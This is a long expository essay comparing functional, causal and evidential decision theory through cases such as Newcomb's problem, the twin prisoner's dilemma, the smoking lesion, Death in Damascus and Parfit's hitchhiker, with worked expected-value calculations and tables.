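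A functional decision theorist knows that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and asks which choice it should lead to. She will get $1,000,000 if it leads them both to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads them both to defect, so she cooperates. She never considers the two cells in which the players choose differently, because she does not think the same reasoning can lead to different choices.

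An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate. Unlike a functional decision theorist, she would still cooperate if the two choices matched for some unrelated reason. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she recognises as a fellow cooperator, but a functional decision theorist defects against someone who is sure to cooperate whatever their opponent is like, because that person's choice does not depend on her reasoning.

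The argument requires the twin to have the same information as the agent, because a function guarantees the same output only for the same input. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, include this condition in their version of the case. They argue that the agent controls the output of her own algorithm, because she is free to cooperate or defect, and that she therefore controls the twin's output too, because the twin runs the same algorithm. A causal decision theorist will object to the last step and say that each player controls only what happens in her own room.

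### The act and the type of reasoning behind it

Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens to explain the disagreement. If the word "the" occurs twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty *tokens* of one *type*. Crossing out one token leaves the other nineteen unchanged, but changing the word's spelling would change all twenty.

A causal decision theorist thinks of her act as a token, a single event. When she imagines acting differently, she changes only that event and its effects. A functional decision theorist thinks of her act as the output of a type of reasoning that may have several tokens, one in her own head, another in her twin's and perhaps a third in a predictor's model of her. In Soares and Levinstein's words, she intervenes "on the algorithm, not on the action," so when she imagines a different output, she changes it in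 every token at once.

The slogan can mislead, because FDT takes an agent's algorithm as given rather than recommending one. She asks what would happen if that algorithm reached a different conclusion. Gauthier and Fisher instead compare the dispositions she might have had and tell her to act on the best of them.

She also doesn't think she can change the past. If the predictor wrote "one box" on a slip of paper last week, those words have been there ever since. She thinks that what the predictor wrote already depended on the output of her reasoning, and that she is now working out that output by weighing the results of each possible output.

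### Is it only a common cause?

Common causes may seem to explain why the calculators agree, without any new kind of dependence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about agents that must learn to predict an environment they are part of, uses this principle to explain how an agent may behave like something else in its environment because the two share causes. An agent that is unsure what those causes were should then treat its own behaviour as evidence about the other's. In the paper's main example, an AI agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and the common cause is presumably whatever process produced both copies.

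Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events. But they imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe, both doing the same sum correctly. The natural explanation would be that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Two species might also independently develop the same theory of rational choice. If members of each then met in a prisoner's dilemma, their choices would match without a shared history to explain the match. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we might then speak of laws of nature or mathematical structures, but that the link would not have to be causal. They take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

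A defender of Reichenbach could reply that even the aliens share a universe with us, and so perhaps some very remote causes. But there is a more ordinary reason to think that common causes don't explain every such correlation. Once a smoker knows whether she has the lesion, she learns nothing more about her chance of cancer from the fact that she smokes, because knowing the common cause removes the correlation. Now suppose a woman knows exactly how the factory built both calculators but has not done the sum. She knows all the relevant history, yet she can still learn what one display shows by reading the other. She was missing a fact of arithmetic, which is not an event in the history of either machine.

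Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, allows both ways of speaking by placing the output of the decision algorithm "causally (or explanatorily) upstream" of the decision. Kocurek also calls it a "common cause" of the decision and the prediction, but puts the term in quotation marks. Mathematical facts can explain events without causing them in the usual way. For example, every attempt to arrange seven square tiles into a solid rectangle with more than one row and more than one column fails because 7 is a prime number.

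Choosing between the two descriptions does not settle what the agent should do. Kocurek, who favours CDT, could call the output a common cause and still defect against a twin, because CDT considers only what the act causes. Functional decision theorists ignore the lesion, which is also a common cause, so they need a reason to treat the output of the decision function as up to the agent when the lesion is not. They can say that the agent's present reasoning is itself a run of that function, so she determines its output by reaching a conclusion. A causal decision theorist will answer that she is carrying out only one run, and that the run in the other room is a separate event. The two sides agree about every physical fact in the case but disagree about what the agent is deciding.

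### Changing the agent's program

Some participants in online discussions of FDT prefer a test that seems not to need functions. Suppose you can choose the program an agent runs. On this test, a forecast depends on the agent to the extent that it would still match her choices whichever program you picked. A forecast based on reading her program passes, because if you gave her a two-boxing program, the forecaster would predict two-boxing. A forecast based on her eye colour fails, because a new program wouldn't change her eye colour.

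The test also clearly covers a forecaster who has never seen the program but has watched the agent play a hundred earlier rounds, since a different program would have led to different choices in those rounds and so to a different forecast. The person who proposed the test thought Yudkowsky and Soares's definition missed this case. Another contributor replied, it seems correctly, that the definition covers it because the agent computed the same decision function in every earlier round and the forecast depends causally on what she did in them.

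The test has two problems. First, choosing the program before the forecast helps cause the forecast, so the test measures an ordinary causal effect, like that of the pill that turns a causal decision theorist into a one-boxer. Second, the test gives the wrong result for twins, who are supposed to be the clearest case of subjunctive dependence. If you replace the program in one twin, the other will carry on as before, and their choices may no longer match. To get the intended answer, you have to imagine changing the program in both twins at once. That requires knowing which systems are running the same program, which again raises the question of what it is to compute the same function.

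### Is there a fact about which function a system computes?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that no fact beyond our interpretation of the symbols determines whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours would not and omits it when ours would. Given 2 + 2, it shows −4. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator reverses the sign of the sum, so it computes a different function from ours. But if people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation.

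The same would then be true of an agent and the predictor's simulation of her. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm would depend on how we interpret its output. Under FDT, she should take one box if it does and both if it doesn't, so FDT's advice is arbitrary if the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

MacAskill expects a theory of physical computation to create a different problem. On most such theories, a system computes a function if its physical states map onto the steps of the computation, and many mappings are usually available. Part of the US economy might happen to map onto the agent's decision function. To imagine a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to whether she should take one box.

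One reply, which appears among the comments on MacAskill's essay, is that a difference in notation does no harm. If the agent's output is "two-box" and her simulation's output is "deux boîtes", she can still see which of her options goes with which of its outputs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay from July 2026, develops this into a revised version of the theory. Two functions f and g are *isomorphic* if there is a reversible relabelling *a* of the inputs and another, *b*, of the outputs, such that

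g(a(x)) = b(f(x))

for the inputs that matter. For MacAskill's calculators, *a* leaves the inputs alone and *b* reverses the sign. The agent can use this link without deciding what the minus sign "really" means.

On the revised theory, she begins by working out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it. Then she looks for processes in the world that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process. For each one she calculates

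p × (her payoff if the process matches her choice) + (1 − p) × (her payoff if it ignores her choice),

where *p* is her probability that the isomorphism is real. She departs from CDT only if some choice does better by this measure. Suppose she is unsure whether the other player is really her twin, and expects anyone else to defect. Defecting will get her $1,000 in either case. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, so she should cooperate if *p* is above 0.001. The economy drops out of the calculation because nobody has given her any reason to believe in an isomorphism that she could exploit.

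This handles the minus sign well, but relabelling alone proves very little. In a single choice between two options, any output can be matched with any other by picking suitable labels, so a twin who always did the opposite would count as isomorphic too. The evidence has to come from how the two systems behave over many inputs, so the essay recommends searching for inputs on which they diverge. This also helps against contrived mappings, since someone can always invent a mapping that fits an economy's past behaviour but won't be able to use it to predict what the economy does next. The drawback, which the essay accepts, is that FDT's advice then depends on which isomorphisms an agent can find, so two agents in the same situation may rationally choose differently.

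Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that other views besides FDT need facts about computation, since many people think that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. Demski agreed that a good account must not link an agent's choice to the economy, and that less indeterminacy is better. His reply will not persuade anyone who rejects computational theories of the mind, but it means that MacAskill's argument, if it works, counts against much more than FDT.

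### Near-copies and mistakes

The examples so far have used a perfect twin. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) objects that real cases involve reasoners who are merely similar, such as two brothers or two successive versions of an AI model. The blogger sees no way to tell whether one brother's decision function would have had a different output if the other's had, without relying on how often their choices match, which is the kind of correlation FDT was supposed to go beyond.

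The same essay describes a paradox. Suppose somebody who has been psychologically identical to the agent up to now is going to defect. It seems that the agent should defect too. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are not running the same algorithm after all, so she should defect. A functional decision theorist can answer that the agent does not know what the other person will do, and that the right advice for her depends on what she believes. If she is confident that they reason alike, she should cooperate, and if the other person defects anyway, she was wrong that they reason alike. This answers the practical question but leaves the difficulty unresolved for the essay's question, which is what she has most reason to do given all the facts.

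Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence without removing it. If two calculators perform the same calculation, a cosmic ray may change one display, or someone may misread the number, but one display is still a good guide to the other. Likewise, the prediction must match the agent's choice to the extent that the predictor has made no mistakes.

This is easy to apply when the errors are random slips. Suppose the twin computes the same function as the agent but presses the wrong button 1% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Defecting is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The agent should still cooperate, and with these payoffs she should do so unless the twin slips almost half the time.

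Subjunctive dependence is harder to establish when the predictor uses a simplified model of the agent, which computes a slightly different function. Even if his record shows that the model is right about 99% of people, we can't tell from it whether his forecast for this agent would have been different if her reasoning had led to the other choice, because the model may leave out the step that her decision depends on. Soares and Levinstein hold that the model's output and the agent's should still vary together if the approximation is decent, but they admit that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

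Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Demski suggests that an agent might sometimes discover them more easily than causal facts. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation match its every move. It may conclude that it controls the simulation long before it discovers that the two run on separate computers.

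## How each theory calculates the value of a choice

Under FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results. To do this, she needs a way to work out what else would be different if the output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the causal graph, which many causal decision theorists use. It is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to one of its direct effects.

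The graph of Newcomb's problem begins with the agent's disposition, labeled "predisposition". Arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the opaque box, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty based on his prediction. Her act and the contents of the box determine her payoff, V. No arrow joins the act to the prediction, and they usually match because the same disposition causes both.

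### The three rules

Let E stand for expected value, and let F be the output of the decision function that the agent is now using. For each option *a*, the theories tell her to calculate

EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

and to choose the option with the highest result. (The full rules also cover anything she observes before choosing, but here she sees nothing that bears on the forecast.)

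An evidential decision theorist supposes that she has learned that she takes one box, and uses every link in the graph as evidence. She reasons backwards along the arrow from her disposition to her act, and concludes that she probably has a one-boxing disposition. Then she reasons forwards along the other arrows, and infers that the predictor probably noticed this disposition and so probably filled the box.

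To calculate the value of one-boxing, a causal decision theorist erases the arrow from her disposition to her act and sets the act to "one box". She then follows the only arrow leading out of the act, which goes to her payoff. The erased arrow was the only path through which her act could be evidence about the box, so her disposition, the prediction and the box keep the probabilities they had before.

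A functional decision theorist draws the graph with F in place of the disposition. Arrows run from F to her act and to the prediction. When she sets F to "one box", she recomputes both, and then the contents of the box. She has no arrow to cut, because none points into F.

| | What she supposes | Chance that the box is full | Chance that she has the smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she does *a* | Changes with *a* | Changes with *a* |
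| CDT | She sets her act to *a* | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| FDT | She sets the output of her decision function to *a* | Changes with *a* | Stays the same |

Causal and functional decision theorists both object to choosing by conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

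Suppose an agent must choose between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and starts out nearly certain that she will take the $1, she will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, which would mean a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1, as she expected. Defenders of EDT can say that no sensible person would start with that belief, but the EDT formula does not rule it out. Under causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT), she takes the $100. CDT evaluates a choice by setting her act, and FDT by setting the output of her decision procedure, and neither changes the chance of a cosmic ray.

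All three theories agree whenever the agent's act is correlated only with its own effects. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT and CDT agree if nothing depends on the agent's decision function except her own act, because setting F then has the same results as setting the act.

### FDT in Newcomb's problem

The chance of a full box is 99% if the agent sets F to "one box" and 1% if she sets it to "both boxes". EDT uses the same probabilities, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and she takes one box. EDT works only if the agent has some doubt about what she will do, but a functional decision theorist can set F to "both boxes" even if she is certain that F outputs "one box".

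In fact she will be nearly certain of this, because she can follow the argument above, so she will be about 99% confident that the box is full. With that confidence, a causal decision theorist would value two-boxing at $991,000 and one-boxing at $990,000, and would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine F having a different output, and in that case the box is probably empty. Her confidence that the box is actually full doesn't enter the comparison. Causal decision theorists think this is the mistake, because it ignores her best information about what the box contains.

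The calculation may also look circular, because her model contains a variable for the calculation's own result. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is harmless, because she needs a name for the result but does not need to know its value in advance. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

### FDT and the smoking lesion

The EDT and CDT calculations for Newcomb's problem also work for the smoking lesion if we change the labels. The lesion replaces the disposition, cancer replaces the prediction of two-boxing, and death replaces the empty box. FDT needs a new graph, because cancer does not depend on the output of anyone's decision function.

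This graph is hard to draw because the lesion is supposed to influence whether people smoke, but it cannot change F. A lesion can change which function a person runs, but not what a given function returns for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. These preferences produce two decision functions. The lesion determines which one controls the act, and the agent cannot tell which one she is running.

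Suppose that she does have the lesion, and let *p* be the probability that she assigns to this. Let *q* be her probability that the other function, the one belonging to people without the lesion, would output "smoke". A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, which is worth $10,000, and a person without it has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Setting the output of her own function then gives

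smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The second half of each line is the same, because if she lacks the lesion, the other function decides what she does. The expected value is therefore higher for smoking by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the chance that she has the lesion and $1,000 is the value of smoking. If *p* is 0.2, the difference is $200.

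This sum counts smoking as worth $1,000, which is odd because the agent is not supposed to know that she enjoys it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she uses her preferences without knowing what they are. They call the case badly confused, partly because they agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is contrived to make people choose in ignorance of their own desires. Their other reason is that the correlation could not exist among evidential decision theorists. An agent who follows EDT could be right about the correlation only if the people around her decided by some other method and she didn't know it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

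Soares and Levinstein discuss a lesion case in which the agent knows what she wants. She can shoot a tyrant, which is worth 10 if she hits him and −30 if she misses. One person in five has a lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot but also makes them miss. Again, the lesion cannot act on F, so Soares and Levinstein have to add that some people shoot and others abstain whatever they conclude, and that the lesion affects how common each sort is. People with and without the lesion are equally likely to act on their reasoning. For those who do, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. Soares and Levinstein admit that completing the story differently could change the answer.

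The smoking case therefore does little to support FDT over CDT, which also recommends smoking and does so by a simpler argument. The case does help to show that a lesion differs from a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist who would commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction would turn down a commitment not to smoke, even one that began before any cancer developed, so the two cases differ by her own standards. She can still insist that the difference matters only until the predictor has made his prediction.

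### Setting the decision instead of the act

Some philosophers have tried to justify one-boxing within CDT. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT recommends taking one box if we distinguish the agent's act of reaching for the boxes from her decision, which is the state of mind (beliefs, desires and an intention) that causes the act.

In Eells's earlier causal graph, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision then causes the act. Since the agent knows what she has decided, she learns nothing more about the unknown factor or the prediction from her act, and she should take both boxes. Spohn, who had been a two-boxer since 1976, instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then causes the predictor to fill that box, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary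 reason to decide that way.

Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, people should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, they may as well smoke. In the third story, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. Spohn thinks a rational person in this story should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He likens Newcomb's problem to the third story and reaches a similar conclusion about the toxin puzzle, where a firm decision by midnight to drink the toxin causes both the payment and the drinking.

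Spohn counts all this as CDT because every arrow in his full graph stands for ordinary causation, and because he still tells the person with the gene to smoke. If we leave the decision out of the graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the earlier prediction, which he explains by the fact that the decision is their common cause. Soares and Levinstein call his theory a "very non-standard version" of CDT.

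Timing is a problem for Spohn, because a decision can cause a prediction only if it comes first, and the agent seems to decide when she is already standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, he says, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and they may have unnoticed commitments too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A causal decision theorist can accept that the agent had such a commitment and still ask why she should keep it now. Spohn answers that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, but this makes a decision in his sense look much like the binding that other causal decision theorists already recommend. His theory, like Fisher's, has trouble with forecasts made before the agent was born, when she had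 not yet decided anything. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph, and also arrives at one-boxing.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the alternatives easier to compare by pairing each ordinary variable with a "mechanism" variable, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, so the graph doesn't need a separate disposition. An agent who sets only her act cuts its link to the rule, while one who sets the rule changes both her act and the prediction.

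MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent sets her rule instead of her act, and she uses a "logical" notion of causation instead of a physical one. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why both changes are needed.

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, setting the act | Two boxes | Defect |
| CDT, setting the rule | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

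In the twin case, the two players run on identical source code. On the physical view, this code is a common cause of both players' rules, so setting a player's rule doesn't change her twin's, and she defects. On the logical view, identical code must produce the same rule in both players, so setting her rule also sets her twin's. Spohn's proposal is close to the middle row, since he moves the intervention back from the act but keeps ordinary causation.

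The physical versions have the advantage that experiments could in principle supply the numbers they need. To learn what do(Act = a) would lead to, researchers could assign acts at random to similar people, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. For the middle row they could assign decision rules. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of a logical intervention. (Sjölander adds a different variable to his own model, for the decision theory that each agent follows.)

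### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem divides people's intuitions, so critics of CDT have looked for cases where its advice seems wrong to almost everyone. One comes from an old story that Gibbard and Harper made famous among philosophers. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as recorded in Death's appointment book.

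In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts which city the agent will be in and has already written it down. If she goes to a different city from the one Death wrote down, she survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

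Suppose a causal decision theorist is 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus. She must then be 90% confident that Death will come there. Since her act does not cause his destination, she uses this probability to evaluate both options. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $899,000. So she plans to flee. But once she expects to flee, she also expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Whichever city she settles on, going to the other then has the higher value under CDT.

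Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds that she should not act until her beliefs reflect all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Her own calculations are part of this evidence. When fleeing looks better, she should become somewhat more confident that she will flee, and so that Death will be in Aleppo, and then calculate again. If she adjusts gradually, she reaches an equilibrium where neither option looks better. If *d* is her probability that Death will be in Damascus, this happens when

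(1 − d) × $1,000,000 = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which gives *d* = 0.5005. She is then 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and she values each option at $499,500. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce permits her to do either. If she flees, she will have paid $1,000 to die in Aleppo.

A functional decision theorist stays. If F is "stay", Death will be in Damascus and she gets $0. If F is "flee", Death will be in Aleppo and she gets −$1,000. Under EDT she also stays, since fleeing would be conclusive evidence that Death is in Aleppo.

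The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes things worse for CDT by having someone offer the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so letting it choose her city gives her an even chance of surviving. A causal decision theorist at Joyce's equilibrium turns it down. By her calculation, each city is worth $499,500, so tossing a coin between them is worth $499,500 minus the dollar. She does no better by calculating before she reaches equilibrium, because a toss between two options is never worth more than the better of the two. FDT values the coin at

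0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499,

and compares this with the $0 she will get by staying without it. She buys it. The causal decision theorist also knows that she will certainly die without the coin and has an even chance with it, but her theory does not let her use this knowledge when she compares her options.

Causal decision theorists have several replies. Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the situation, not the theory. Wherever the man goes, he would have lived if he had gone to the other city. Joyce accepts that an agent may rationally choose something she knows she will regret, as long as she has used all her evidence about what her acts would cause. A functional decision theorist denies that the man would have lived, because if he had chosen differently, Death's book would have been different.

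*Dicing with death* points out, in reply to Ahmed, that his argument ignores how deliberation changes the agent's beliefs. As soon as she leans towards staying, going to Aleppo looks better, so under CDT she can never settle on staying instead of buying the coin. The only equilibrium seems to be one where she is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. This corrects a mistake about what CDT advises, but an agent who follows CDT still ends up without the coin.

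Schwarz sees a limit to this kind of defence. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, and his sister will immediately kill the agent if the agent ends up unsure what to do. The agent should surely just pick a city, although whichever she picks will then look worse than the other. Schwarz concludes that decision theory needs to cover problems without an equilibrium, but he isn't sure how. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's theory is already a partial version of FDT, and that adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences would turn it into FDT.

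The coin is the strongest part of this case against CDT, because refusing to buy it looks foolish even to many people who would take both boxes. But it may count only against particular versions of CDT, since Soares and Levinstein allow that another version might recommend buying the coin.

### Dominance

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The argument uses no probabilities. But everyone agrees that this kind of argument sometimes fails, as in the case of the student who decides not to study. An agent may use it only if her choice makes no difference to which column of the table she is in, and the theories differ on what counts as making a difference.

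The same four outcomes of Newcomb's problem can go into a different table.

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates now. If the predictor never makes mistakes, we can delete the second column, and one-boxing is better in the remaining column. A causal decision theorist will object that the agent can't hold the predictor's success fixed. The predictor has already made his forecast, so whether it is right depends causally on what she does. A functional decision theorist has a similar objection to the original table, because the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

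Yudkowsky and Soares define a version of dominance for FDT. One option dominates another if switching the output of the agent's decision function to it is sometimes better and never worse, holding fixed the relevant subjunctive dependencies. By this standard, two-boxing does not dominate. They say EDT can also have its own version, in which refraining from smoking "dominates" because it has the higher conditional expected value. This stretches the word, since it compares averages instead of the outcomes in each possible state. They conclude that the usual argument for two-boxing only restates CDT's way of comparing options. In their view, changing the agent's act while holding the forecast fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

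They also imagine asking a causal decision theorist, who has just left with $1,000, what would have happened if she had taken one box. She says she would have left with nothing. If the predictor is perfect, she is describing a case in which he makes a mistake. She can reply that she doesn't expect him ever to make one, and is only saying what was in the box.

So the dominance argument begs the question against FDT if we treat it as a proof, because it assumes that only causal influence can make a difference to which column the agent is in. But people also find this assumption plausible for reasons that do not come from CDT. Many are persuaded, before they have heard of any decision theory, by imagining a friend who can see into the boxes and would advise taking both. A functional decision theorist has to tell the agent to ignore the friend's advice.

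Soares and Levinstein try to weaken the appeal of causal dominance with a case they call Death on Olympus. The agent can go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she will have a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to her. Death has again predicted where she will go.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
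|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing Olympus is worse than either alternative in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. The causal decision theorist dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. Functional and evidential decision theorists climb the mountain, die there and get $500. A determined two-boxer can still say that, with Death waiting on Olympus, the climbers would have done better to stay in Damascus. But an agent who follows this advice must give up $500 for a survival that she knows she will not get.

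## Choosing after seeing what was predicted

When the box is opaque, the agent can't see what the predictor has done, and EDT and FDT both recommend leaving the $1,000. The two theories recommend different choices if she can see what the predictor has done before she chooses.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't enforce the agreement, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If he drives her to the city, should she pay him?

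A causal decision theorist will not pay, because she is already safe and (leaving aside guilt, gratitude and reputation) paying has no good effects. An evidential decision theorist will not pay either. She already knows she has reached the city, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If they promise anyway, the driver will probably detect the lie and leave them to die.

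The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. If she does see two full boxes, then under CDT taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the second is worth $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures, because her choice is no longer evidence about a box she can see into. The predictor can foresee that followers of either theory would take both boxes, so these agents usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

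Meacham explains that Gibbard and Harper had already used transparent boxes to defend CDT. Evidential decision theorists often asked why causal decision theorists were not rich if they were so rational. Gibbard and Harper replied that evidential decision theorists do no better when the boxes are transparent, although people who take one box whatever they see usually get a million.

### Why the two cases are equivalent

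The driver's offer and the transparent boxes have the same structure. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth about a million dollars if he predicts that she will give up $1,000 after receiving it.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| He provides the benefit and she gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| He provides the benefit and she keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
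| He does not provide the benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome makes no difference to what an agent should choose. (The last row assumes that she takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty.)

Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because one description draws attention to death in the desert and the other to a pile of money. The hitchhiker case also has a moral side, since a traveller who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. But that applies equally to the intuition that the traveller should pay and the intuition that the agent should take both boxes. A causal decision theorist can add that most people care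 about keeping their word, and that CDT tells a traveller who cares about it enough to pay. That motive is absent from the choice between boxes, which is therefore a better test of the theories.

### How FDT uses an observation

When a causal decision theorist sees a full box, she conditions on this observation, so she assigns probability 1 to the box being full, and then compares her acts. A functional decision theorist uses the observation to determine which output of her decision function to set. The function takes observations as inputs, so it has one output for a full box, F(full), and another for an empty box, F(empty). The predictor forecasts F(full), so the prediction depends on F(full). The prediction determines what is in the box, and therefore which of the two outputs she acts on. When she sees a full box, she sets F(full) and recomputes everything that depends on it, including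 whether the box is full.

Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. If F(full) is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor gets this right and she receives $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that he gets it wrong and leaves the box empty, in which case F(empty) decides whether she takes the $1,000. If F(full) is "both boxes", the box is full only if he makes a mistake. The two values are

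one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first part of the second total as "$110,00".) One-boxing comes out at least $979,010 ahead for every value of *q*. She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty box.

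This may look like ignoring the evidence, and MacAskill gives an example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If FDT evaluates choices by her original probabilities, it seems to recommend avocado. Abram Demski replied that FDT compares ways of responding to observations. Even by her original probabilities, she does better by choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer than by choosing avocado regardless.

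In the sandwich case, finding the best response in advance leads to the same choice as updating on the evidence. The two methods can lead to different choices when something depends on how an agent would respond to an observation, even if she never makes it. The predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do if she saw it full, so F(full) affects her payoff even if she sees an empty box.

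### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to her observation. They present the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. There are four policies in the transparent boxes problem.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
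|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and take it if the box is empty. This predictor only forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, so taking the $1,000 when the box is empty costs her nothing.

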